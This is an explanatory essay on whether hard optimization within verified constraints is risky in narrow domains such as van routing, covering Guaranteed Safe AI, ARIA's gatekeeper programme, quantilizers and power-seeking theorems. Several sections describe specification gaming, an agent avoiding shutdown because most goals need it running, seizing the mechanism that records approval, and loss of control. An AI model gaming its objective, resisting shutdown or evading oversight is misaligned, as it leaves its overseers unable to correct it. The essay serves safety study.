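# Is hard optimization within verified constraints dangerous in narrow operational domains?

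## What a verified optimum is and why its safety is disputed

Mathematical optimization is the search for the best choice that a set of constraints allows. Companies and public bodies have used it for decades to plan delivery routes, divide generation among power stations, roster airline crews and schedule factories. In many of these jobs the software uses exact optimization, which means it returns a plan with a proof that no better plan exists in the mathematical model, or that a better one could improve on it only by a stated margin. Some AI safety researchers distrust always taking the best-scoring option, arguing that a stronger optimizer with similar constraints would exploit whatever the model leaves out. Whether this concern applies to a narrow job such as routing vans depends partly on what an optimum is.

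### A workshop with two products

Take a workshop that makes $x$ cabinets and $y$ desks a week. A cabinet earns £700 and a desk £500. Each cabinet needs three hours on the saw and one in the finishing room, and each desk needs two hours in both. The saw runs 19 hours a week and the finishing room 12. Either product takes four boards, and the store holds 40. In hundreds of pounds, the owner's problem is:

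$$\text{maximize } 7x+5y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 3x+2y\le 19,\quad x+2y\le 12,\quad 4x+4y\le 40,\quad x,y\ge 0.$$

This is a linear programme, because the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums. The permitted plans form a polygon, and plans that earn the same profit lie on a straight line. As the profit rises, this line moves across the polygon, and the last point it touches is a corner (or a whole edge, including its corners, if the line is parallel to one). Here the corner is $x=3.5$, $y=4.25$, which earns £4,575. This plan uses the saw for exactly 19 hours and the finishing room for exactly 12, and leaves nine boards unused.

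This lack of room follows from the geometry. In two dimensions, at least two constraints meet at a corner, and the solution there uses up both. With a thousand variables, an optimal corner uses up at least a thousand constraints, counting those that stop a quantity from falling below zero. Planners use the word "slack" for time, stock, staff or capacity that a plan does not need if everything goes as modelled. An optimal plan keeps slack only where using it up would not improve the result.

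The workshop cannot sell half a cabinet, so $x$ and $y$ must be whole numbers. Rounding doesn't help, because four of each would need 20 saw hours, which is too many, and three cabinets with four desks earn only £4,100. Solvers handle this with branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule, which shows that no plan can earn more than £4,575. It then splits the problem into plans with at most three cabinets, which can earn no more than £4,350, and plans with at least four, which can earn no more than £4,550. Splitting the second branch further, it finds a usable plan of four cabinets and three desks that earns £4,300, while the best remaining bound is £4,533. The difference, 5.4% of the plan's value, is the optimality gap. One more step finds five cabinets and two desks for £4,500. The branch capped at £4,350 cannot beat that, so the solver discards it without exploring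 it, and the gap closes to zero. On large problems, users often stop earlier, at a gap they find acceptable.

The winning plan uses all 19 of the saw's hours, so if changing a blade takes half an hour, the last piece will be late. The second-best plan, four cabinets and three desks, earns £200 less but leaves the saw free for an hour. The model doesn't include blade wear, so that spare hour doesn't count in the plan's favour.

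### What the proof covers

Anyone can check by hand that five cabinets and two desks respect the limits. These limits are therefore verified constraints, meaning that the solution provably satisfies them within the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes extending this kind of assurance to advanced AI. It describes a family of systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. At best the certificate is a formal proof, and failing that it may be a bound on the probability of a violation.

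The workshop has a small version of all three. The hours each product takes are its world model, the weekly limits are its specification, and the finished search tree is its certificate. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's research-programme thesis of May 2026, lists branch and bound among the classical forms of certificate.

The proof holds only "relative to the world model". If a cabinet really takes three and a quarter hours on the saw, the proof stays valid but the plan fails. Any difference between the model and the real system, including anything the model omits, is a model gap, and a proof inside the model gives no information about it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and ask that the world model cover every effect relevant to the specification and overestimate those effects where feasible. They would also account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at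 most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With daily steps and an $\epsilon$ of one in a thousand, that bound is about 69% over a year. They also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

Engineers can write adequate models by hand where they know or control the operating environment, as with aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-written models will work for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or delicate ecosystems. For people, they suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for each. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model at all by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world,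 and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reply, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and a powerful search may settle on exactly the plans for which it is false.

The same paper acknowledges much of this as Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop tracking it once a system optimizes against the measure. A specification may therefore need to be very accurate when the optimizer is strong. One of the paper's design rules reduces this problem by requiring that a safety specification can be satisfied completely, so that a system gains nothing by pushing further. The saw limit has this property, since 18 hours satisfies it as fully as 19, but the profit objective lacks it because more profit always scores higher, so the search continues until it reaches the best corner.

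### Hard and mild optimization

Hard optimization means taking the highest-scoring option found, however unusual it is. Exact optimization is hard optimization with a proof that no other option scores higher. Mild optimization is any method that deliberately stops short of the highest-scoring option to limit unforeseen harm.

A well-defined example is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that its operators trust, such as plans weighted by how likely a human planner is to choose them. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution and picks from that fraction at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the guarantee that the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from the base distribution, and the expected harm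 from a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times.

The reason takes one line. Write $D(a)$ for the probability of option $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ for its probability under the quantilizer. Cutting the distribution down to a fraction $q$ can multiply the probability of any single option by at most $1/q$. So if $c(a)\ge 0$ is a cost that the score leaves out,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

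Suppose one in a thousand of the plans a foreman might draw up would wreck the saw, at a cost of £50,000. The foreman's expected loss is £50 a week, and a 0.1-quantilizer's is at most £500. A hard optimizer has no such limit, because if a plan that wrecks the saw scores highest, the optimizer picks it every time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee requires an upper limit on whatever good the score leaves out. Without one, rare and enormous hidden benefits could make the base distribution look harmless on average even if most of its high-scoring options did damage, and the quantilizer might select the damaging options while excluding the beneficial ones. If the hidden effects average no worse than $-k$ under the base distribution and none exceeds $+c$, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score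 minus $k/q$ minus $c(1-q)/q$. Setting $c=0$ recovers the simple rule.

Carey also considers the reverse case, where the hidden harm is bounded, and finds that the quantilizer loses its advantage. If no option can hide a loss larger than $c$, the hard optimizer is guaranteed at least the best available score minus $c$. At least one of two guarantees, this one or the one from copying the base distribution, then beats the quantilizer's. In a narrow domain where the worst unmodelled loss is a late cabinet, there is therefore no mathematical reason to prefer a quantilizer, though there may be one where the loss could be ruinous.

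Repetition also weakens the protection. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This may be because a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each day can make a particular ten-day sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution, which matters if the harm comes from the sequence as a whole.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose scores deliberately missed the designer's aim. A learner that maximized the score gamed it on all three. The simulated car, rewarded for moving right, sat on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finish. A one-legged robot, rewarded for leaning forward, fell over. The pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its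 purpose. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the maximizer on all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation of the demonstrations only on the robot task, at $q=0.01$, and somewhat worse on the other two. The experiments are decent evidence against maximizing a badly wrong score, but much weaker evidence that quantilizing is better than imitating people.

### Two positions and three kinds of harm

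Those who see little danger in fully optimizing a narrow task point to how little the program can do. A route planner's action space, the set of outputs it can choose from, contains only ordered lists of stops. It produces a one-shot plan, meaning that it computes a list and halts, with no feedback on the result and no further action. Its limits are easy to state, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing safety specifications is routine in automated controller design. They also describe an AI that only extends a library of formal proofs, and argue that its confinement restricts its potential for power-seeking, which means choosing actions because they keep more future options open. On this view, a bad route plan costs money until its users notice and correct the model, while deliberately using a second-best plan would waste fuel every day to guard against something the program cannot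 do.

The opposing position starts from the model gap. No score covers everything people care about, and a harder search finds more of the places where the score and its purpose diverge. MIRI quotes Taylor's example of a system that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. As a real case on a smaller scale, Carey cites simulated creatures that learned to move by drawing free energy from errors in the simulator's physics. Formal results on incomplete objectives also support this position. Its holders are only partly reassured by verified constraints, because the people who wrote them had the same incomplete understanding as the people who wrote the score. They also doubt that giving a generally capable system a narrow task makes the system itself narrow.

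The two camps often have different harms in mind. One is costly fragility, where a plan without slack fails because a blade snaps or a supplier is late. The operator pays for most of the loss, and so has the motive and the information to add some slack.

Harm to people outside the model is different because it can happen while the plan runs exactly as intended. A trading system's objective, for example, doesn't include the savers ruined by a market crash. The operator may never notice the harm, or may have no reason to change anything, so a correction usually has to come from a regulator, a court or a union.

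Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct the system. Dalrymple and colleagues summarize the main arguments for expecting it from very advanced AI. A specification doesn't fully capture what its writers meant. In a conflict of interests, the more intelligent party tends to win, as a grandmaster beats a novice. And a system that learns from human approval might do best by seizing the mechanism that records it. These arguments concern systems that plan over time and can act on the people and machinery around them.

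Evidence about one of these harms is weak evidence about the others. If an airline's rosters collapse, it has a fragility problem, but no number of collapsed rosters would show that rostering software resists a shutdown. Similarly, decades in which no solver escaped its operators' control do not show that nobody outside the model was hurt.

### A government programme that faces the question

The dispute matters in practice because the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK state research funder, is running a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that models the consequences of another AI's actions and lets it operate only within agreed limits. The programme would demonstrate the idea in at least one narrow domain where full deployment was worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple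 named electricity grid balancing, supply chain management, clinical trials and mobile networks as possible early demonstrations. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's targets as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA then changed the plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 ARIA interview, Dalrymple said that frontier models had outpaced expectations and would probably soon acquire many of the needed capabilities by default. ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning strand and put the money into general tools for modelling and verification. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software interacts with physical processes. First-phase projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the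 trade.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, makes cybersecurity the initial focus in the May 2026 thesis, which still lists energy dispatch, transport routing and inventory management as possible later domains. ARIA cites the speed of AI progress and the open availability of AI with dangerous uses as reasons for the change, and Dalrymple adds in the 2025 interview that feedback comes much faster in information technology. These reasons have little to do with whether optimizing a grid is safe, and no failed trial on a grid or a supply chain prompted the decision, so it isn't evidence for either side of the dispute.

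Ammann outlines two forms the later applications could take. One is a planning tool whose recommendations carry "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model", and a human dispatcher can reject them. The other is a closed loop in which a certified combination of main controller, monitor and backup runs the physical process directly.

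## Exact solvers in routing, refining and factory scheduling

Planning tools whose advice a person can reject are much older than ARIA's programme. In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US Air Force, devised the simplex algorithm, which solves a linear programme by moving from corner to corner of the set of permitted plans until no neighbouring corner scores better. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that the algorithm's first sizeable test was a diet problem with 77 variables and 21 constraints, which took 120 person-days of calculation. By 1953 a card-fed calculator could solve a similar problem in about eight hours, and by the end of the decade the oil industry was making significant use of the method.

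### Petrol, pits and factories

A refinery mixes streams of different quality into petrol that must reach a minimum octane rating. Petrol above the minimum earns nothing extra, a loss the trade called "octane giveaway". According to *Chemical and Petroleum*, a history by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, W. W. Cooper was working on this problem for Gulf Oil when a chance lunch led the mathematician A. Charnes to join him. In 1952 they and Gulf's R. Mellon published a linear programme that met the fuel's ignition and volatility requirements. In *A Gasoline Blending Problem*, Manne studied a blending operation at the Union Oil Company of California that grossed on the order of $100 million a year. A 1956 survey, *Applications of Linear Programming in the Oil Industry*, gives examples from drilling, manufacturing and distribution. By 1990, according to *A History of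 Mathematical Programming in the Petroleum Industry*, the industry was using these techniques for everything from strategic planning to process control.

Refiners adopted the optimizer to remove octane giveaway, which is a form of slack. This was fairly safe because a refinery can test a finished blend before selling it. If the model's blending figures are wrong, the batch fails the test and the refinery blends it again. The test doesn't depend on the model, so it catches errors that a proof based on the model cannot.

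Problems with whole-number choices came later. Bixby lists the first successes of a commercial branch-and-bound program in the 1960s: relocating Philips factories in Europe, choosing ships and aircraft for British military deployments, planning refinery investments at British Petroleum, and selecting coal mines for the National Coal Board to close. The coal mine plans could seriously harm people outside the model, since the objective can be written without including the miners' livelihoods.

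Exact methods took longer to work for factory scheduling. Each pair of jobs that needs the same machine requires a choice of which goes first. Ten jobs that each visit ten machines give 45 pairs per machine, or 450 choices. A problem of this size appeared in 1963, and mathematicians didn't prove an optimal solution until 1989. Many factories relied instead on rules of thumb, such as running the shortest job first, so their record with proven optima is shorter than the age of linear programming might suggest.

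### The UPS delivery routes

The best-known routing deployment isn't exact either. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes ORION, which orders the day's 140 to 160 stops for each of UPS's 55,000 US van drivers. The team could write the task as an integer programme, but solving it took too long. A van leaves as soon as it is full, and one idle minute per driver per day would cost UPS $15 million a year. ORION therefore uses a metaheuristic, a set of rules for repeatedly altering a route to find a cheaper one, with no proof of how close the result is to the best. This is still hard optimization, because ORION searches for the lowest-cost route it can find.

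The first version of UPS's routing software saved money in laboratory tests, but when the team followed its routes in a car, they concluded that drivers couldn't use them. The routes changed unpredictably from day to day and ignored how the van was loaded, so drivers would have lost time hunting for parcels. The routes also put business deliveries late in the day, when customers expected a collection, and broke the regular patterns that drivers had learned to avoid schools at closing time. The map data contained errors too. UPS halted testing and gave the team twelve months to prove the idea or shut it down.

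The company had few written rules about what made a good route, so the team spent months building routes by hand to find out. They then limited how early or late each customer could come in the sequence, based on delivery history, and added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, both of which make accidents more likely. These are soft constraints, which the search can break by accepting a worse score. The team spent almost all of this effort on closing the model gap and very little on searching harder.

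UPS expanded its use of the system from 21 drivers in 2008 to a planned 55,000 by the end of 2016. It put the cost at $295 million and the savings up to December 2015 at $320 million, so the system had only just paid for itself. The better-known savings figure of $300–400 million a year was a forecast for full deployment. A finance group with no stake in the project checked the estimates, which makes them more credible than most company claims.

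Several people can correct an ORION route. Planners monitor each van's workload while it is being filled and move work between vans. They can also change the limits on a customer's place in the sequence, or set a time buffer so that the route doesn't run up to the last permitted minute. Holland and colleagues admit that ORION "misses many elements that a human would easily notice" and that some drivers do better without it. *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, a Transport Topics article from near the end of the rollout, reported that the route stayed fixed once the driver left. UPS has since moved towards recalculating routes during the day, according to *UPS Orion AI*, a blog post by a routing-software vendor.

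### How much stronger the solvers became

The argument that hard optimization is safe in these domains relies on solvers having become far more powerful without any of them escaping control. The main measurements of that growth in power come from Bixby and from *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022), which also cites an earlier test by Andrea Lodi.

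| Problems and period | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1988–2004 | 3,300× | 1,600× | Bixby |
| Linear, 2001–2020 | 9× | about 20× | Koch and colleagues |
| Whole-number, 1991–2007 | 29,000×, release by release | held fixed | Bixby |
| Whole-number, 1991–2007 | 68×, first release against last | held fixed | Lodi, cited by Koch and colleagues |
| Whole-number, 2001–2020 | 50× | about 20× | Koch and colleagues |

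Two of these rows cover the same product over the same years but differ by a factor of more than 400. Bixby compared each release of the solver CPLEX with the one before it, using problems that at least one of the two could solve, and multiplied the average gains together. Lodi ran the first release directly against the last. Both tests stopped a run after 30,000 seconds. Lodi's result understates the gain because a problem that would have taken the old release a century counts as 30,000 seconds. Bixby's may overstate it because different problems produced the gains at different steps, and no single problem necessarily benefited from all of them. Bixby's result also calls for caution because he worked at Gurobi, which sells a solver. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the company's chief executive, who designed and analysed a widely used benchmark,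 had an incentive to show progress.

Koch and colleagues ran old and new solvers on the same modern computer and compared the fastest from each generation on every problem. For whole-number problems, they put the combined gain from better software and faster hardware at about a thousandfold. That average excludes problems that either generation failed to solve within a day. No old solver could finish 149 of the 240 problems in a standard benchmark within 24 hours, while the new ones typically needed under two minutes. Progress has continued since then. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points to growing use of graphics processors, which the leading solvers didn't exploit in 2020.

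No solver is known to have resisted correction or acted outside its task in all this time. If search power were dangerous in itself, a thousandfold increase should have produced at least a warning sign, so the history is some evidence against that simple version of the worry. But speed is an odd measure of power here, because a faster solver can't improve on a proven optimum, such as the workshop's £4,500. Faster solvers let planners write bigger models and close gaps they used to tolerate, which can remove slack and make plans more fragile, but the programs still produce the same kind of output. The growth in speed is therefore good evidence about searching harder through a fixed type of plan, but it tells us little about optimizers that can do more kinds of things.

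### What a clean record can prove

Statisticians have a simple tool for a record with no accidents in it. Suppose each of $n$ independent trials has the same probability $p$ of a catastrophe. The chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would occur only one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

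If solvers ran for an illustrative 50,000 site-years (2,000 sites for 25 years each) without a catastrophe, the "rule of three" would put the 95% upper bound on the catastrophe rate at about 3/50,000, or 0.006% per site per year. With 10,000 sites in operation, that bound would still allow 0.6 catastrophes a year. Even a long clean record therefore can't show that the rate is as low as it would need to be for a catastrophic harm. Confidence that the real rate is far lower has to come from understanding how solvers work.

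The independence assumption is also doubtful. Thousands of sites run the same few commercial solvers, so a flaw in one product could affect all its users at once. If the proper unit is the software release, the twelve CPLEX releases that Bixby tested count as twelve trials, and the exact formula gives a bound of 22% per release. The right number of trials lies between twelve and 50,000 and depends on the harm, because a badly entered delivery time is a local accident, while a fault in the solver's code is present at every site that runs it.

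Applying the bound to a different kind of optimizer is a larger problem, because the calculation assumes that past and future trials share the same $p$. An AI agent that can write code, send messages and learn from results has a different $p$ from a program that prints a list of stops. For the agent, $n$ starts at zero, and with no trials the upper bound is 100%. Using the old evidence for the agent requires an argument that whatever mechanism kept the solvers safe is also present in the agent, and more site-years of routing can't replace that argument.

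Human review affects the record as well, because the trials test the solver and its supervisors together. Suppose reviewers stop a fraction $d$ of dangerous plans, and a fraction $s$ of the accidents that do happen becomes public. The bound on dangerous plans is then

$$\frac{3}{n(1-d)s}.$$

If reviewers catch nine in ten dangerous solutions and half of all accidents come to light, the bound for the 50,000 site-years rises twentyfold, to 0.12%. An operator who removes the reviewers should use the higher figure. For example, ORION's first version produced routes bad enough to stop the project, but the team tested them in a car first, so they do not appear in accident records.

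Published accounts also favour successes. The ORION paper appeared in a journal's section for the Franz Edelman Award, a prize for achievement in operations research, and all five authors worked for UPS. They mention that an earlier project failed because of careless deployment, but give no details. This bias weakens the evidence about costly fragility and harm to outsiders more than the evidence about loss of control, since a routing program that resisted its operators' control would be hard to keep secret.

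### When AI writes the model

Specialists wrote nearly all the optimization models behind this history. Companies now have language models that turn a written description of a business problem into constraints and solver code. The solver is the same, but the model gap now comes from the language model's formulation rather than a specialist's.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, gave 561 problems to eleven language models and ran the resulting 6,171 programs. The solver reported an optimal solution for 4,602 of them, but 338 of those (7.3%) had the wrong value. As a group, the correct programs took about half to two-thirds as long to solve as a conventional formulation, but 1.5 to 2 times as long as an expert one. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to guide an evolutionary search for faster formulations.

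*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) includes a small example of how the errors arise. A company has to decide which sites to open, and the cheapest valid plan costs 590. If the program leaves out the sites' capacity limits, one site serves everybody and the cost falls to 565. If it leaves out the cost of opening a site, the total falls to 315. The solver labels all three answers optimal. Removing a limit can only add to the permitted plans, so the best total can never get worse, and a manager who looks only at that total may mistake the error for a saving.

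Checking the total against a known answer helps but isn't enough. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) reports four AI-written programs that misrepresented the problem but still produced the right number by coincidence. One had altered network links that the best path happened not to use, so it could give a wrong answer with different data.

Error messages catch even less. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 21–31% of failures are pure coding errors, the kind these messages reveal. In one demanding test, 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave the solver a problem it could solve, but only 0.5% gave it the right problem. A better check, also described in the survey, is to change the numbers in a constraint and see whether the best score changes. If it doesn't, the constraint may be missing. But the change has to be big enough to affect the best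 plan. The workshop's best plan uses 28 of its 40 boards, so cutting the stock to 35 would leave the profit unchanged even in a correct model.

Constraints are a leading source of these mistakes. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) attributes 37.3% of errors on one benchmark and 20.0% on another to missing constraints. In *FrontierOR* (2026), badly specified constraints were the largest category of errors for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1%, while programming mistakes were the largest for Claude Fable 5. *SemOPT* (2026) corrects formulations automatically, but constraints were still the largest source of the mathematical errors that remained. It attributes this to the unstated requirements that constraints carry. UPS had the same difficulty with unwritten rules that its drivers knew.

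*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test. It rebuilt 31 tasks from paid industrial projects worth $3.68 million. Eleven AI models worked from the clients' original material and could question a simulated client at any point. Hidden checks then compared each plan with the client's real constraints. Between 45% and 88% of plans passed, depending on the model. The plans that passed scored about as well as the human experts' solutions, so the models' main weakness was identifying the constraints. Constraint errors made up 42.7% of Claude Opus 5's errors, but most errors by Grok 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, concerned the objective or the handling of uncertainty.

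These rates will probably fall as models improve, but the timing of the questions may matter as much as the models' skill. The models asked the simulated client 87% to 98% of their questions before writing any solver code. Later questions were rarer, but for some models they were much more likely to resolve a specific problem. The UPS team discovered what its model lacked only after it had routes to follow in a car.

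## Why a route planner has no reason to seek power

Since a clean record isn't enough, the safety case for routing software has to rest on how the software works. A courier firm, for example, might use an exact solver to plan one van's round of twelve deliveries. Each evening the program reads a file with the addresses, the driving time between each pair, the hours when each customer can take a parcel and the length of the driver's shift. It returns the order in which the van should visit the addresses. It stops when it has proved that no permitted order is quicker. If it hasn't proved this within ten minutes, it stops anyway and returns the best order found, with the most time that any other permitted order could save. It gets no data on how the round went, and the next evening it starts again from a new file.

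Twelve stops can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways, and the 150 stops of a UPS round in more than $10^{262}$. The larger problem needs a much more efficient search, but every possible output is still a list of addresses.

### A hub and four destinations

Many AI safety researchers expect advanced AI to seek power because some subgoals, such as survival or money, help with almost any final goal. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of the idea for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and each state gives a fixed reward.

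Suppose the agent has two moves. Going left takes it to state A, where it stays for good. Going right takes it to a hub, from which it can go on to B, C or D and stay there. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. An observer who doesn't know the rewards treats them as independent draws from the same distribution. Each of the four final states is then equally likely to be the best, so

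$$P(\text{hub is optimal})=P\big(\max(R_B,R_C,R_D)>R_A\big)=\tfrac{3}{4}.$$

The agent goes to the hub because its best destination usually lies beyond the hub. It doesn't need to value freedom to do this. If A represents being switched off, staying on is optimal for three-quarters of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state $s$ by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

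$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can collect from $s$, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, state A has a power of £50, the average of one draw, and the hub has a power of £75, the average of the highest of three draws.

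The result doesn't depend on drawing rewards independently. If a reward function pays 10 at A and nothing elsewhere, changing which state gets the 10 gives four versions, counting the original, and three of them favour the hub. In general, Turner and colleagues prove that if the final outcomes reachable through one move include a copy of those reachable through another, and the agent can't reach either group any other way, at least as many of the rearranged reward functions favour the first move as the second. In Pac-Man, being caught leads to a single game-over state, while survival leads to thousands of alternatives. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones that look nothing like the game's own score.

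If the agent can instead go from the start to A, B, C or D in one move, each is the best choice a quarter of the time, and going through the hub never beats going direct. The starting point has a power of £80, the average of the best of four draws, and going to the hub would lower the agent's power by closing off A. Turner and colleagues prove that no state's power can exceed the expected reward of the best state. An agent has that maximum power when it can reach every state in one move with certainty and stay there. The courier's solver is in much the same position because it can return any permitted route immediately, so no preparatory move would widen its choice.

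Even when an agent does have to travel, the optimal move may not be the one that gives it more power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which the move that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3 on a scale from 0 to 1) is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This can happen when the more powerful position leads to more destinations but the routes to most of them are longer.

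### How much the theorems prove

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results fall far short of showing that AI systems would disempower people. The theorems support a claim about avoiding shutdown, which matters most if a system already has a dangerous goal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Their definition of "power" is just being well placed to reach one's goals, which an agent devoted to saving whales would seek too.

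Thorstad's most damaging example shows how much the conclusion depends on the way a modeller counts states. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large closed network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep. Under most reward functions, the optimal policy is then to enter Dreamland and never leave. Similarly, splitting A into ten states in the example above would make the left-hand move optimal ten times in thirteen. Either real agents would behave this way, and engineers would have an easy way to make them stand down, or they would treat the ten states as one, and the number of states was never good evidence about whether agents would avoid shutdown.

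Another objection is that training doesn't assign the rearranged rewards at random. Similarly, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and could not easily have grown up with those two values swapped. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that avoiding bad incentives may still be hard.

These objections are strong against reading "three times in four" as a forecast, but they don't refute the underlying mechanism. An agent whose best outcomes all require it to keep running has a reason to keep running. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly defends a core of the thesis, and finds it more likely to predict behaviour where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even randomly selected desires would bias an agent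 towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off some of an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes a different part of the thesis, the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so there is no moment when it fails to pursue a goal it holds. The follow-up post *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal* grants that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it. That concession limits the argument's practical force, because people who worry about AI need to predict only what systems will tend to do, and they can do that if keeping a goal is usually useful.

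Settling for less than the best plan wouldn't remove the incentive. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports that Turner and Tadepalli later extended the theorems to a class of sub-optimal policies, and that Krakovna and Kramar extended them to agents that learn their own goals. Turner and Tadepalli's version covers even a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every plan equal probability. A courier firm would therefore gain no protection against power-seeking by replacing its exact solver with a milder one. The firm's protection comes from the kind of job the solver does, whether Turner or Thorstad is right about more general agents.

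### Three restrictions that people often merge

People who call routing software "narrow" may mean any of three restrictions, each of which blocks something different: its action space is limited, it stops after producing one output, or its model leaves out the software and the people who run it.

A limited action space blocks outputs of the wrong type. The courier's search compares orderings of addresses, so it can't choose to send an email or make a bank transfer, even if that would serve the objective. The program also does things like write log files, but the search doesn't choose among those actions. A small action space isn't enough by itself, though. A Pac-Man player has only four moves, but staying alive is still optimal for most reward functions because the player chooses repeatedly.

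A route planner that stops after one output can't react to what happens next. If the dispatcher cancels the job after four minutes, the search can't respond. It also can't try a route, learn that the driver followed it, and build on that success. But a single output can still be as harmful as its type allows, as when a program prints the design of a weapon and then halts.

The third restriction is that the score can depend only on the courier's file, which holds no facts about the solver, the computer or the dispatcher. If two routes take equally long but one would make the dispatcher less likely to replace the software, they get the same score. The solver may return that route by coincidence, but the search can't favour it for that reason. A route may still have unplanned effects, such as exhausting a driver whose tiredness the model omits.

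*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain why this separation matters. Alexei plays a video game through a controller from outside the game, so he can optimize it without thinking about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She has to reason about herself, could improve herself and may alter her own goals by mistake. The courier's solver resembles Alexei with a very small game. Its computer is in the same world as the vans, however, so the separation holds only because the model leaves out the computer and its operators.

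### Selection and control

The theorems describe an agent that acts one step at a time, whereas the courier's solver compares finished routes. Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes these two processes, both of which people call optimization. A selection process can try any option and get feedback on each, and only its final output counts. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and each choice affects what it can do next.

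Demski doesn't claim a sharp boundary between selection and control. A chess program is a controller because it can't take a move back, but it picks each move by selecting among many candidates. A good search algorithm is also a kind of controller, because each option it evaluates uses up time. Branch and bound, for example, has to decide repeatedly which branch to explore next. Power here would mean more memory or a longer time limit, since either would help the algorithm. But it chooses only among branches, and no choice of branch can obtain either.

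A route planner's incentives depend more on the period over which its score adds up than on how often it runs. Suppose the firm starts rerunning its solver every ten minutes with the van's current position, much as UPS has moved towards recalculating routes during the day. The solver and the van now form a controller, but each run still minimizes only the rest of today's driving and gets no credit for making the next run easier. If the firm instead trained the whole loop to maximize profit over a year, the system could score higher by choosing today's route for its effect on tomorrow, including on whether drivers and dispatchers keep following the software's advice.

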